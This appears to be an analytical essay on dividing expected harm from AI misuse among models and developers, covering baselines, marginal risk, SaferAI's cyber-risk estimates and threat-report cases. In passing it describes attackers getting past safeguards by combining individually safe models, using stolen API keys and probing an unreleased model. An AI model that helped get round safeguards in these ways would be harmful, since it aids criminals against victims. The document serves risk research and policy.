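# Attributing aggregate AI misuse risk to individual models and developers

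## Why one total of expected harm is hard to divide among AI models

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to help it break into company networks or a terrorist group uses one to help it develop a biological weapon. Researchers and regulators would like to know how much harm AI misuse adds to the world each year, and how much of it to attribute to each model and its developer. The yearly total is hard to estimate. Even if someone knew it exactly, it would be hard to divide, because many models can now give an attacker much the same help.

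Because future harm is uncertain, analysts work with expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times its severity, added up over all outcomes. If outcome ω has probability p(ω) and does harm H(ω), expected harm is Σ p(ω)H(ω). A disaster that does 10,000 units of harm (deaths, dollars or some mix of them) and has a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected harm of 100 units a year, the same as a nuisance that is certain to do 100 units of harm every year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, defines the risk of an AI system as expected harm over a stated period. Under that definition, a model's risk depends on the data, the computing power and the conditions of deployment, which for misuse include the other models an attacker could use.

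Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gangs that extort money from small companies with ransomware. If a model reduces the skill and time each attack takes, the gangs attack more often and succeed more often. Developers try to prevent this uplift with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing abusers' accounts. Accessible uplift is the uplift an attacker can still get despite safeguards and access rules. A very capable model with strong safeguards may have less accessible uplift than a weaker model with none.

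How well safeguards hold depends heavily on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through an app or paid API, so it can monitor for abuse and cut users off. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't easily see what they do with it or recall the copies. The same report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. So even if a company secures its closed model, attackers may soon get similar abilities from an open-weight one.

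Since late 2023 the leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities. Under these policies, a developer must add protections or hold a model back when it reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to a person of modest skill who wants to make a chemical weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks, and more than a dozen companies had followed by the time the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, published its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

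These policies consider each model separately, an approach that works for products in other industries. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Multiplying that limit by the hours that all planes fly gives a ceiling for the whole fleet, because one plane's crash doesn't take the place of another's. The risk of AI misuse can't be added up this way, because misuse of one model can take the place of misuse of another.

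### Three models and 100 units of harm

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, give attackers the same kind of help, and an attacker who has one of them gains nothing by adding a weaker one. On its own, A would add 60 units of expected harm a year, B 90 and C 100. When all three are available, attackers use C, the strongest, so the models together add 100 units.

| Model | Harm added if it is the only model | Harm added by the other two without it | Harm saved by removing it |
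|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Sum | 250 | | 10 |

Neither way of dividing the 100 units of expected harm among the models adds up to 100. The harm each model would cause if it were the only one available sums to 250 units. The harm prevented by removing each model while the others remain sums to only 10, which leaves 90 units assigned to no model, even though none of that harm would occur without the models.

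Of the 100 units, 60 come from attacks that any of the three models would make possible, 30 from attacks that need B or C, and 10 from attacks that need C. Removing a single model prevents only the harm that no other model would make possible, so the first 90 units remain whichever model is removed.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that real attackers may not know which model would help them most, may find switching a nuisance, and may do more with two models together than with either one. The example leaves out these complications on purpose, and even without them there is no obvious way to divide the harm among the models.

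Lawyers and philosophers call this difficulty overdetermination, which occurs when more than one cause would have been enough to bring about an outcome. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) starts from the best-known case, in which two people separately light fires that merge and destroy a house. Under the but-for test, the most common legal test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. Either fire would have destroyed the house without the other, so the test finds that neither person caused the loss.

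According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law holds two culpable people liable when each one's act was enough to do the harm. Ferey and Dehez point out that showing an act wasn't necessary for a harm doesn't show that it contributed nothing. The last column of the table applies the but-for test numerically, so its zeros for A and B don't show that either contributed nothing.

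### Three reasons for wanting a division

Whether those zeros are a mistake depends on what the division is for. People want to divide the total for at least three purposes, which they often fail to distinguish.

A developer about to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to stop the release, wants to know whether it will add harm. The answer depends on the baseline, which is the state of the world against which one measures added harm. If B and C are already out, releasing A adds nothing. If A had come out first, it would have added 60. Both answers are correct for their baselines, and there are several baselines to choose from.

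Setting a limit that a model has to meet is a separate problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. Suppose society would accept 50 units from A, B and C together. Withdrawing C leaves 90, and withdrawing B as well leaves 60. The regulator can reach 50 only by tightening the limits on all three, including A, even though removing A alone would not reduce the total.

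In practice, nobody has announced a figure like 50. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a problem with limits that take rivals into account. If each company accounts for the risk from its competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

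Then there is the matter of who answers for harm that has already happened. Here the comparison with the two fires starts to strain. Both fires reached the house, whereas an attacker may well have used one model and left the others idle. The law treats that situation differently. When one sufficient cause gets in ahead of another, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the person behind the cause that did the work is liable and the person behind the forestalled one isn't. By that reasoning an attack carried out with A would point to A's developer, even if C would have served the attacker just as well. (It might point to no developer at all, since a later criminal's deliberate act often breaks the chain of liability.)

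A's developer could therefore be right that the release added nothing and still be bound by a strict limit and accountable for a particular attack. A single percentage for A couldn't be used to measure what the release added, set the limit and assign responsibility for the attack all at once, even if it came from a principled rule such as the Shapley value, which averages a model's contribution over every order in which the models could have arrived.

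### How marginal risk entered AI policy

Policy debate has mostly dealt with marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the risk the model poses with no baseline subtracted. The term "marginal risk" came into AI policy through an argument about open-weight models. Critics pointed to dangerous things that people could do with these models, and defenders replied that people could do the same things with closed models or a search engine.

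*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) attributes the recommendation to judge open models against closed models or older technology to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned this advice into a procedure. An analyst identifies the threat, assesses the risk and defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk open models add, judges how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found this analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse.

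In early 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* assessed the risk added by open models in two trial cases. It judged that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had tools and defenders could use AI too. For fake sexual images of real people, it judged the added risk considerable and good defences hard to find. On this view, a model that only repeats what is in Wikipedia adds no risk, however alarming its text looks.

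In July of the same year, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them, and it also based its analysis on marginal risk. Public commenters, including Microsoft, Meta and several civil-society groups, generally agreed with that approach. The aim was fairness, so that open models wouldn't face stricter rules than closed ones with a similar balance of benefits and risks. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

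The NTIA asked about open models as a class, but in their safety frameworks companies began to compare their own models with competitors'. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a narrow provision of this kind for an extreme emergency. Anthropic adopted broader wording in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in 2025. Williams and colleagues counted at least six organisations, of the thirteen with a framework, that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors by October 2025. Some of the clauses let a company loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

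Each of these comparisons can be sound while total expected harm still rises. The Frontier Model Forum calls this risk creep, where many releases each add too little risk to cross any threshold but together add a lot. The measurements behind the comparisons are also weak. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and rival models.

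Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across developers as an open problem. They ask how to conceive of risk so that developers' figures are comparable and reflect the risk accumulating across the whole ecosystem. They class this as a shortcoming of implementation, meaning that people agree on what to do but fail to do it. That seems too generous, because the problem would remain even if the developers of A, B and C agreed on a baseline and measured everything perfectly. Their figures would sum to 250 if the baseline were a world without AI models, and to 10 if it were a world that already had the other two.

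## Defining the total: which harm, which actors, which baseline

Before there is a total to divide, an analyst has to settle more than the baseline: what kind of harm counts and in what unit, over what period, which attackers matter, and whether the safeguards work as well as the developers promised. Some of these choices change the answer more than adding or removing a model would.

The quantity to divide is total added harm, which is expected yearly harm with all existing models available minus expected yearly harm at the baseline. For A, B and C, it is 100 units a year if the baseline is a world without AI models.

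### What counts as harm

Estimates of the annual global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares 27 of them to set a baseline for judging the effect of AI. Security companies have a commercial reason to publish large figures, and estimators also disagree about what counts as cybercrime. Using mainly surveys of victims in the UK and the US, the paper estimates the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose roughly $200 billion of that directly to criminals. Businesses lose another $200 billion, including the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence makes up the remaining $100 billion.

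The total depends heavily on which costs it includes. The estimate covers online fraud, partly because criminals often commit it with personal data that hackers stole. It leaves out interrupted business, damaged reputations and the value of stolen intellectual property, which are much harder to estimate. It counts spying by governments, but the theft of a fighter jet's design would add mostly the cost of cleaning up after the breach. It also counts spending on defence, so if fear of a model led companies to buy more security software, the total would rise even if no attacker ever succeeded with that model.

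Total added harm is also a net figure, because removing every model would take away the help AI can give defenders too. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI's overall effect on cybercrime is beneficial. An analyst who counts only the attackers' gains is measuring gross harm, which is larger.

Dollars are a suitable measure of harm from cybercrime, but most people would measure the harm from a biological attack in deaths. Adding the two requires putting a dollar value on a human life, which people find very hard to agree on. It's simpler to keep two totals and divide each separately among models and developers, especially since models that are interchangeable for a hacker may not be for someone working on a pathogen.

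*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) lists several more choices, including the period and the territory over which to measure risk. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year window would miss the attack. An analyst could avoid this problem by counting the harm in the year the model gave the help, regardless of when the attack happens. For territory, US nuclear rules consider people within 1 mile of a plant when they limit the risk to individuals, and people within 50 miles when they limit the risk to society. A fixed radius doesn't make sense for AI, because someone in one country can use a model to attack a computer in any other.

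They also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Cybercrime, like heart attacks, has a large baseline. On the $500 billion estimate, a 20% rise would add about $100 billion a year, and a rise of only 0.2% would still add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues say neither rise would show up clearly in the statistics, because victims under-report and definitions keep changing. Analysts therefore can't find the total by subtracting one year's cybercrime figures from another's and have to model it instead.

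Finally, defining the total requires a rule about causation. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a model should at least pass the but-for test, and that a limit might cover only direct effects, such as harm by malicious users, and exclude indirect ones, such as lost jobs. However, an analyst who applies the but-for test to A, B and C one at a time will count only 10 of the 100 units. To get the total, the analyst has to ask what would happen without any of the models.

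### Whose attacks, and which safeguards

The total also depends on whose attacks it covers. Cybersecurity researchers often use a scale from RAND, a US research institute, that runs from operational capacity 1 (OC1), for hobbyists, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Suppose the 10 units of harm that only C makes possible all come from state agencies. An analyst who counts only criminals would get a total of 90 and find C no more dangerous than B.

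The total also depends on how well the analyst assumes safeguards work. A developer might promise that C's safeguards will stop half of all misuse attempts, when attackers get round them every time. An analyst who relied on the promise would put the harm that C adds on its own at 50 units instead of 100. The total for all three models would fall only to 95, because B would still serve everyone except the attackers who need C. For the total to describe the harm people should expect, it has to reflect how well the safeguards actually work, so someone has to test them.

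### The baselines in use

Developers and analysts compare models with at least five baselines: a world without modern AI, a past year, the developer's own previous model, competitors' models, and human performance.

Comparing today with a past year can give different results from comparing it with a world without modern AI, though people often treat the two baselines as the same. Suppose ransomware has spread since 2023 because criminals found easier ways to launder money. An analyst who uses 2023 as the baseline will wrongly attribute the extra attacks to AI. The analyst can avoid this error by estimating how many attacks would happen today without AI models, though that is harder than looking up figures for 2023.

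Unlike the other baselines, a comparison with human performance measures ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta has used "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of a worrying ability. Turning such a comparison into a figure for harm requires an estimate of how many attackers could already get a biologist to help them. The example with A, B and C has no such estimate, so it gives a figure for C only under the other baselines.

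| Baseline for model C | Added harm already in the baseline | Harm C adds |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0 | 100 |
| A past year when only A was out | 60 | 40 |
| The developer's previous model, if it was as strong as A | 60 | 40 |
| Competitors' current models, A and B | 90 | 10 |
| A, B and a rival's expected model as strong as C | 100 | 0 |

The last row is the case that Koessler and colleagues warned about in 2024. They thought it unclear whether a company should count its competitors' expected models, and worried that doing so could encourage recklessness among developers. Suppose A and B have been released, so the total is 90, and two companies are about to release C and an equally strong model, D. Each developer expects the other's model and calculates that its own will add nothing. Both release their models, and the total rises to 100. If each had measured against only the models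 already released, each would have found that its model added 10 units.

By June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' policies, Anthropic's policy came close to allowing this. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold, though it promised to stay more careful than that rival. OpenAI's clause was narrower because it applied only if a rival had already verifiably released a comparable system.

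The same survey found that developers used different baselines. Anthropic compared a model's abilities with a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed the risk, before counting safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information available at the time, including open-weight models. Meta looked for outcomes that people couldn't achieve with existing resources, including other companies' frontier models. Amazon looked for uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which leaves unclear whether a rival's model counts as a tool. C adds 10 units if it does and 100 if it doesn't. The research organisation SaferAI notes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that OpenAI defined one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021.

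Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could gradually raise the combined risk, which they call risk creep. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it gets too high.

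Developers have reasons to prefer a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company with a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. But it concedes that with a moving baseline, one irresponsible release can shift the standard for everyone.

Those arguments are about how to decide on a release. Dividing the total requires a pre-AI baseline, because a baseline that already includes A, B and C makes the total added harm zero, leaving nothing to divide.

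### SaferAI's estimate for cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI published one of the first attempts to calculate a total of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind they calculated the expected yearly damage in dollars:

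damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The nine scenarios are the combinations of attacker, target and attack type left after removing those that were unrealistic, rare, or unlikely to change much with AI.

For the estimate without AI, they used crime statistics and case studies, mostly from before 2024, and had a security expert review each scenario. Their model of ransomware attacks on small companies shows how much guesswork this takes. They started with about 700 criminal groups that rent their ransomware from a supplier. They assumed that about 200 of those had the right size and budget, and that 80 of the 200 targeted companies of this kind. Further assumptions reduced the number to about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group would make about 200 attempts a year, for a total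 of about 2,000 attempted attacks.

They then split an attack into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous step had succeeded. There are eight steps from getting into the network to getting the stolen data out, and their most likely probabilities range from 50% to 90%. Multiplied together, these come to about 8%, so roughly 160 of the 2,000 attacks would get that far. This is a rough calculation from the most likely values. SaferAI's own calculation draws thousands of values from the whole range of each estimate, so it produces a spread of possible damage instead of one number.

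To estimate the damage with AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain problems. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers assumed that every attacker in a scenario uses AI and has unrestricted access to its abilities. They left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around those of even the leading models, though they note that one could multiply the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets access.

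Nine security experts made the estimates for ransomware against small companies in two rounds with a discussion in between, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
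|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Diverting a company's payments by deceptive email | Higher, by the largest multiple |
| Individual or tiny group (OC2) | Stealing data and demanding money | Higher |
| Individual or tiny group (OC2) | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
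| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Sabotage of a small power company | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| Top state unit (OC5) | Spying on weapons makers | Lower |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. When the researchers used Shapley values to divide each increase among the four factors, the factor with the largest share varied by scenario. A hypothetical AI that solved every problem in both tests would raise the damage significantly further.

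The two decreases come partly from the method. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would hinder these attackers, which is at least possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which cut off the expensive end and lowered the average.

The size of the increase is very uncertain. In the one scenario where both groups made estimates, the human experts expected much more additional damage than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as much. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans, but estimated quantities, such as the number of attackers, up to 70% lower. If the same holds elsewhere, the totals for the other eight scenarios are too low. The uncertainty also grows as the AI gets more capable, because the experts had to imagine abilities that nobody had yet seen in use.

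The estimates also err in the other direction, because SaferAI assumed that defences stay the same while attackers improve. This makes them closer to gross harm than to net harm. SaferAI had also not checked the models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and present them as a starting point for others to correct.

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying all these factors was worth the trouble. They preferred to ask experts directly how much damage they expect, partly because the number of attacks might rise sharply in a way that a simple product doesn't capture. Direct estimates may well be more accurate, but the breakdown lets a critic see something a single overall guess wouldn't show, which is that the ransomware estimate depends on there being 10 groups rather than 40.

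None of these figures describes a particular model. SaferAI represented the best AI of late 2025 by combining the Cybench score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the BountyBench score of an OpenAI system, Codex running the o3 model. No attacker could have used a single model with both scores. The estimate also assumes that all the attackers have AI and doesn't distinguish between developers, so it corresponds to the 100 units that A, B and C jointly add. If Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the whole increase as the risk of its own model, they would count the same harm twice. The stand-alone figures for A, B and C add up to 250 for the same reason.

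Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI took the same approach to computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-quality attack software. In that scenario, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. This estimate, too, is for frontier AI in general.

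### Shares that don't add up

Applying the percentage increase from SaferAI's scenarios to the $500 billion that cybercrime now costs would give the wrong result for at least two reasons. SaferAI picked scenarios where it expected AI to make a difference, so the increase across all cybercrime is probably smaller. The $500 billion also almost certainly includes some attacks that AI already made easier, whereas SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI.

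The same mistake is easier to spot when developers report shares. Suppose the total is 100 units. The developers of A and B measure against a world without AI and report 60 and 90 units. C's developer measures against a world that already has A and B, and reports 10. Each figure is correct for its baseline, but they add up to 160% of the total. When shares add up to more than 100%, or to much less, the first thing to check is whether they use the same baseline.

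Shares that add up to 100% can still rest on different baselines. If models A, B and C came out in that order, and each was measured against whatever was already available, the developers would report 60, 30 and 10 units. These add up to 100 because each measurement starts where the previous one stopped. If C had come out first, the same procedure would have given C all 100 units and the other two none.

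## Estimating the harm that each set of models would make possible

The harm function v(S) is the added harm to expect each year if only the models in the set S existed, compared with a world without modern AI. Every figure given so far for A, B and C is a value of this function. A alone would add 60 units, so v({A}) = 60. The 90 units that remain after C's developer withdraws C are v({A, B}), and v({A, B, C}) = 100. With no models, the added harm is 0.

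Most ways of dividing the total compare the harm that different sets of models would make possible, so an analyst needs a value for each set. Three models form eight sets, counting the empty one, and each further model doubles the number, so 20 models form more than a million. Only one of those sets exists at any given time, and nobody can rerun last year with a different set. The analyst has to estimate the other values from assumptions about which models attackers would choose and what they would gain from having more than one.

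### Substitutes, independent chances and complements

The simplest assumption is that models are substitutes, so an attacker who can get several uses the best one and gains nothing from the rest. If uᵢ is the accessible uplift of model i, in units of harm a year, then:

v(S) = the largest uᵢ among the models in S

This rule produced the figures for A, B and C, and it needs only three numbers to estimate the harm for all eight sets. Because it uses accessible uplift, the total would drop to 90 if C's developer could stop every misuse of C, no matter how capable C was.

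Taking one maximum for the whole world works only if every attack that is possible with a weaker model is also possible with a stronger one. Safeguards that fail some of the time break that pattern. If C's safeguards stopped half of all attempts, for example, this method would give a total of 90, the largest of 60, 90 and 50, instead of the correct 95. Taking the maximum for each attack separately and then adding the results gives the correct total.

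Models can also give an attacker independent chances of success. Suppose a group wants to cause a particular disaster, and each of three models would give it an independent 10% chance of succeeding. If the group tries all three, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of success is 27.1%. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units with one model, 190 with two and 271 with three. Each extra model adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if the attempts with the others fail.

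When the chances are small and independent, the combined chance is almost their sum. Three models at 1% each give 2.97%. Williams and colleagues give a similar example for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. They point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, two could double it (the exact figure for independent chances is 1.99%).

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the models succeed or fail independently. If the three models learned from much the same text, they may well miss the same things, and a group that fails because nobody in it can work in a laboratory will probably fail with all three. If the models always succeed or fail together, the combined chance of success is only 10%, the same as for substitutes. If no two of them would ever succeed in the same circumstances, it is 30%, so 27.1% is close to the top of the possible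 range.

Models are complements when they add more harm together than the sum of what each would add alone. Suppose models X and Y would each add 10 units of harm alone but 100 together. Of those 100 units, 80 exist only because attackers have both models. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and correctly find only 10 units.

Models can be complements simply because the factors behind expected harm multiply, as they do in SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks. Suppose attacks without AI do 100 units of harm a year, X doubles the number of attempts, and Y doubles the probability of success. Either model alone adds 100 units. Attackers who use both do 400 units of harm, so the pair adds 300. Murray and colleagues found that the most important factor varied by scenario, which is compatible with different models being good at different parts of an attack. Their estimate combines test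 scores from two companies' systems, so it is easier to defend as the value of v for that pair than for either system alone.

Experiments also provide evidence of complements. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that models that were each safe alone could be harmful in combination. On tasks such as producing insecure code and manipulative tweets, combinations did far better than either model by itself, sometimes by a factor of ten. The experiments measured harmful outputs, not the damage those outputs would do, so they don't supply a value for v(S). But they show that an analyst can't always calculate v(S) from tests of one model at a time, however good the tests are.

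Even without complements, the choice of assumption can more than double the total. Suppose testers found the same stand-alone figures of 60, 90 and 100 for three models, but each model created an independent chance of a single disaster worth 1,000 units. The chances would be 6%, 9% and 10%, which combine to about 23%, so the total would be about 230 units instead of 100.

### Attackers who use only the model they know

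The estimates so far assume that every attacker knows which model is best and can get it. Suppose instead that 40% of attackers use only A, perhaps because it is the only one they have heard of, and the other 60% choose the best model available. If the two groups are alike in every other way, the total is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84.

The same method works for any number of groups. For each group, the analyst lists the models it would consider, finds the largest accessible uplift among those in S, and multiplies it by the group's share of attackers. The sum over all groups is v(S). The table shows the result for every set beside those from the two earlier assumptions.

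| Models that exist | Everyone uses the best | 40% use only A | Independent chances of one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 54 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| A and B | 90 | 78 | 145 |
| A and C | 100 | 84 | 154 |
| B and C | 100 | 60 | 181 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 84 | 230 |

The third column relies on a guess that the 40% would give up on AI if A didn't exist, which is why B and C together add only 60 units. But they might look for a replacement and find C. In that case B and C together would add 100 units, and the world would be more dangerous without A than with it. This is possible because a famous, mediocre model can keep attackers away from a better one. To estimate v(S), then, an analyst has to know both which model each group uses now and which it would use next, but records of use contain only the current model.

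Williams and colleagues, in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, come at the same problem from the developer's side. They consider two equally capable models, one with weaker safeguards, and ask when the developer of the other could lower its own safeguards to match without raising the total risk of misuse. For this to work, they argue, at least these conditions would have to hold:

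- Awareness: attackers know about the rival's riskier model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public.
- Low switching costs: attackers can move to the rival's model with little trouble. They think this is true in most cases but not all. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be hard, since the user may need computing power and some technical skill to run it.
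- No complementarity: attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider this unlikely.

All of these conditions hold in the original example, where everyone uses C. The first two allow an analyst to take the maximum over every model in S. The last allows an analyst to use a maximum at all. It rules out any extra benefit from a second model, so it also fails when the models offer independent chances of success, even though the second model then adds less than the first.

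Suppose A is as capable as C and adds only 60 units because its safeguards are better. A's developer cites C as a reason to drop those safeguards, and A's accessible uplift rises to 100. If every attacker was already using C, the total stays at 100 and the developer has added no harm. If 40% of attackers use only A, the total rises from 84 to 100, so the developer has added 16 units of harm a year even though A is no more dangerous than C.

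### What attackers have been caught using

The best public evidence on how attackers choose models comes from threat reports, in which companies describe the abusers they have caught. It supports parts of all three forms.

Some attackers divide the work between models. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that violated its rules between February 2024 and October 2025, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that such networks increasingly use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware also asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead, or with which model.

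Some malicious users move from one service to another. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI linked it to people whose network OpenAI had disrupted the year before. They appear to have switched to Anthropic's service after OpenAI banned them, although they may have been using both all along.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that is closer to independent chances. A lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks had AI agents vet findings from different AI models. This kind of second opinion helps mainly when the first one is wrong.

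Switching also seems to have become easier, at least for criminals who steal their access. The same activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers use to reach a paid model. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys to several providers' models from one AI vendor and then used those models in its attacks. Attackers like these can switch easily, but only among the models their victims were paying for, which may not include the best one.

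A case from February 2026 shows how little one refusal may achieve. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. That fits the substitutes form, in which removing one model changes little. But the effort also employed at least hundreds of staff, who may have done the planning themselves. If so, the case is better evidence that AI of any kind was adding little to that task than that one model replaced another.

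The substitutes form also predicts that attackers will use the strongest model they can get. Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. The abusers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse involving its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers without permission. (Distillation is a special case because it can add a new model to S, and one that the original developer doesn't control.)

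The missing cases have several possible explanations, with different consequences for v(S). Anthropic says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. If those safeguards kept attackers away, the model's accessible uplift is far below its ability, and it adds little to the total. Alternatively, the weaker models may have been good enough for what these attackers wanted, in which case a stronger one would have added little even without safeguards. Attackers who needed more may have gone to another company, so the harm is still in the total but is attributed to a different developer. Or some attackers may have used the strongest models without Anthropic noticing, in which case those models' accessible uplift is higher than it appears.

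At least one group would have taken the strongest model if it could. The Russian-speaking criminals who stole the keys tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a malicious Android program that queries Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Speed and price probably matter more than ability for a program that only has to work out where to tap on a phone's screen.

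An analyst can't use this evidence to estimate how common each kind of attacker is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel, and it says they aren't typical. If 5 of 50 published cases involved several models, the true share among all abusers could be much higher or lower than 10%. An analyst also can't add up the companies' counts, because abusers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would be counted twice.

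A company also sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic notes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. It can't see what the same people ask a rival's model or do with an open-weight model on their own computers. An attacker who used Claude to write a phishing email and another model for everything else would look like a minor scammer in Anthropic's records.

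Even the record of which model someone used may be wrong. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. If asked, those customers would have said they used Claude. Companies' records can also identify the wrong user, because activity on a stolen key appears under the legitimate customer's name.

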